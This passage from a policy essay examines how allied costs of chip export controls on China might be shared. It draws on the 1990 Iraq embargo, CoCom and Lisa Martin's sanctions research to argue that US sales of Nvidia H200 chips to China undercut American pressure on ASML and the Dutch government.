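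The largest attempt at cost-sharing followed the UN embargo on Iraq in 1990. Under Article 50 of the Charter, a state with special economic problems caused by Security Council measures may consult the Council about a solution. Twenty-one states did so, together reporting losses of more than $30 billion. The Council had no money to give them and could only ask others to help. Most of the help came from a separate group of donors led by the United States, including the Gulf monarchies, Japan and Germany, which pledged more than $10 billion to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. The United States also cancelled about $7 billion of military debt for Egypt, whose troops had joined the war. Aid seems to have depended more on a country's usefulness to the coalition than on its losses. In a chip treaty, a right to consult would be useful mainly if it came with a fund to cover losses.

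Under a purchase guarantee, members would pay only for goods that exist, so they wouldn't have to estimate what a company might have sold. In 1980 the Carter administration took over exporters' contracts for grain that could no longer go to the Soviet Union. Memory chips might suit such a scheme because other customers want them. DUV machines for ordinary chips have few buyers outside China, so governments would have to subsidise new factories to use them. Service contracts can't be stored at all.

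The 25 percent American tariff on H200s bound for China already raises money that could go into a pool. It brought in up to $0.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and at that rate would fund the four-year payment to ASML in about three years. But it raises money only while Washington lets Nvidia sell to China, so the Dutch would be paid from sales that they and the Americans were supposed to be refusing together. A treaty would do better to pool tariffs on ordinary imports from non-members, as Nordhaus's climate club might have done. EU members already share such revenue, keeping a quarter of the customs duties they collect and sending the rest to the common budget.

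### Selling H200s while asking others to stop

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin studied 99 cases of economic sanctions to find out when other countries join the one that leads. She found more cooperation when the leading country accepted high costs itself and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. A government that is visibly losing money is less likely to abandon the effort or take over its partners' customers, so others risk less by joining. An institution gives governments more to lose by backing out. Her findings fit CoCom, where cooperation suffered in the 1970s as Washington sought exceptions for its own companies, and the pipeline dispute, when Europeans could point out that Americans were selling grain to the Soviet Union again.

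By that standard, licensing the H200 weakened the American request. In December 2025 Washington lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Four months later members of Congress proposed ending all of ASML's sales of immersion machines to China. Nvidia's H200 sales to China, at their autumn rate, were worth $9.6 billion a year, about as much as ASML expects from all its sales there in 2026. Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, have argued that such selective enforcement could erode Europe's trust in American leadership on technology, IO+ reported.

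American officials can reasonably defend selling chips to China while blocking machines if their main aim is to hold back Huawei. But that policy also divides the burden most unevenly. If SMIC can't get DUV machines, Huawei makes fewer chips and Nvidia faces less competition for the sales Beijing allows, so the Dutch and Japanese would be giving up sales partly for the benefit of an American exporter. American toolmakers would also lose sales under the bill, so the burden is less one-sided than Dutch critics suggest.

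It's hard to tell how much the H200 licences changed Dutch policy. In public, ministers have objected mostly to American law being applied in the Netherlands, and they would probably have done so without the licences. They have also kept their existing controls. The licences may have done more to weaken the Dutch government's case at home, where critics already accused it of giving in to American pressure.

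The package now before Congress would do little to answer allied complaints. Its 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would not cover the H200, while the House draft of the MATCH Act would stop sales of immersion machines for five years. Congress could remove the most obvious complaint by also banning the H200 for five years, which would cost Nvidia about 2 percent of its revenue. By Martin's reasoning, such a small sacrifice wouldn't prove much about American resolve, but the Dutch government would find an equal ban easier to defend.
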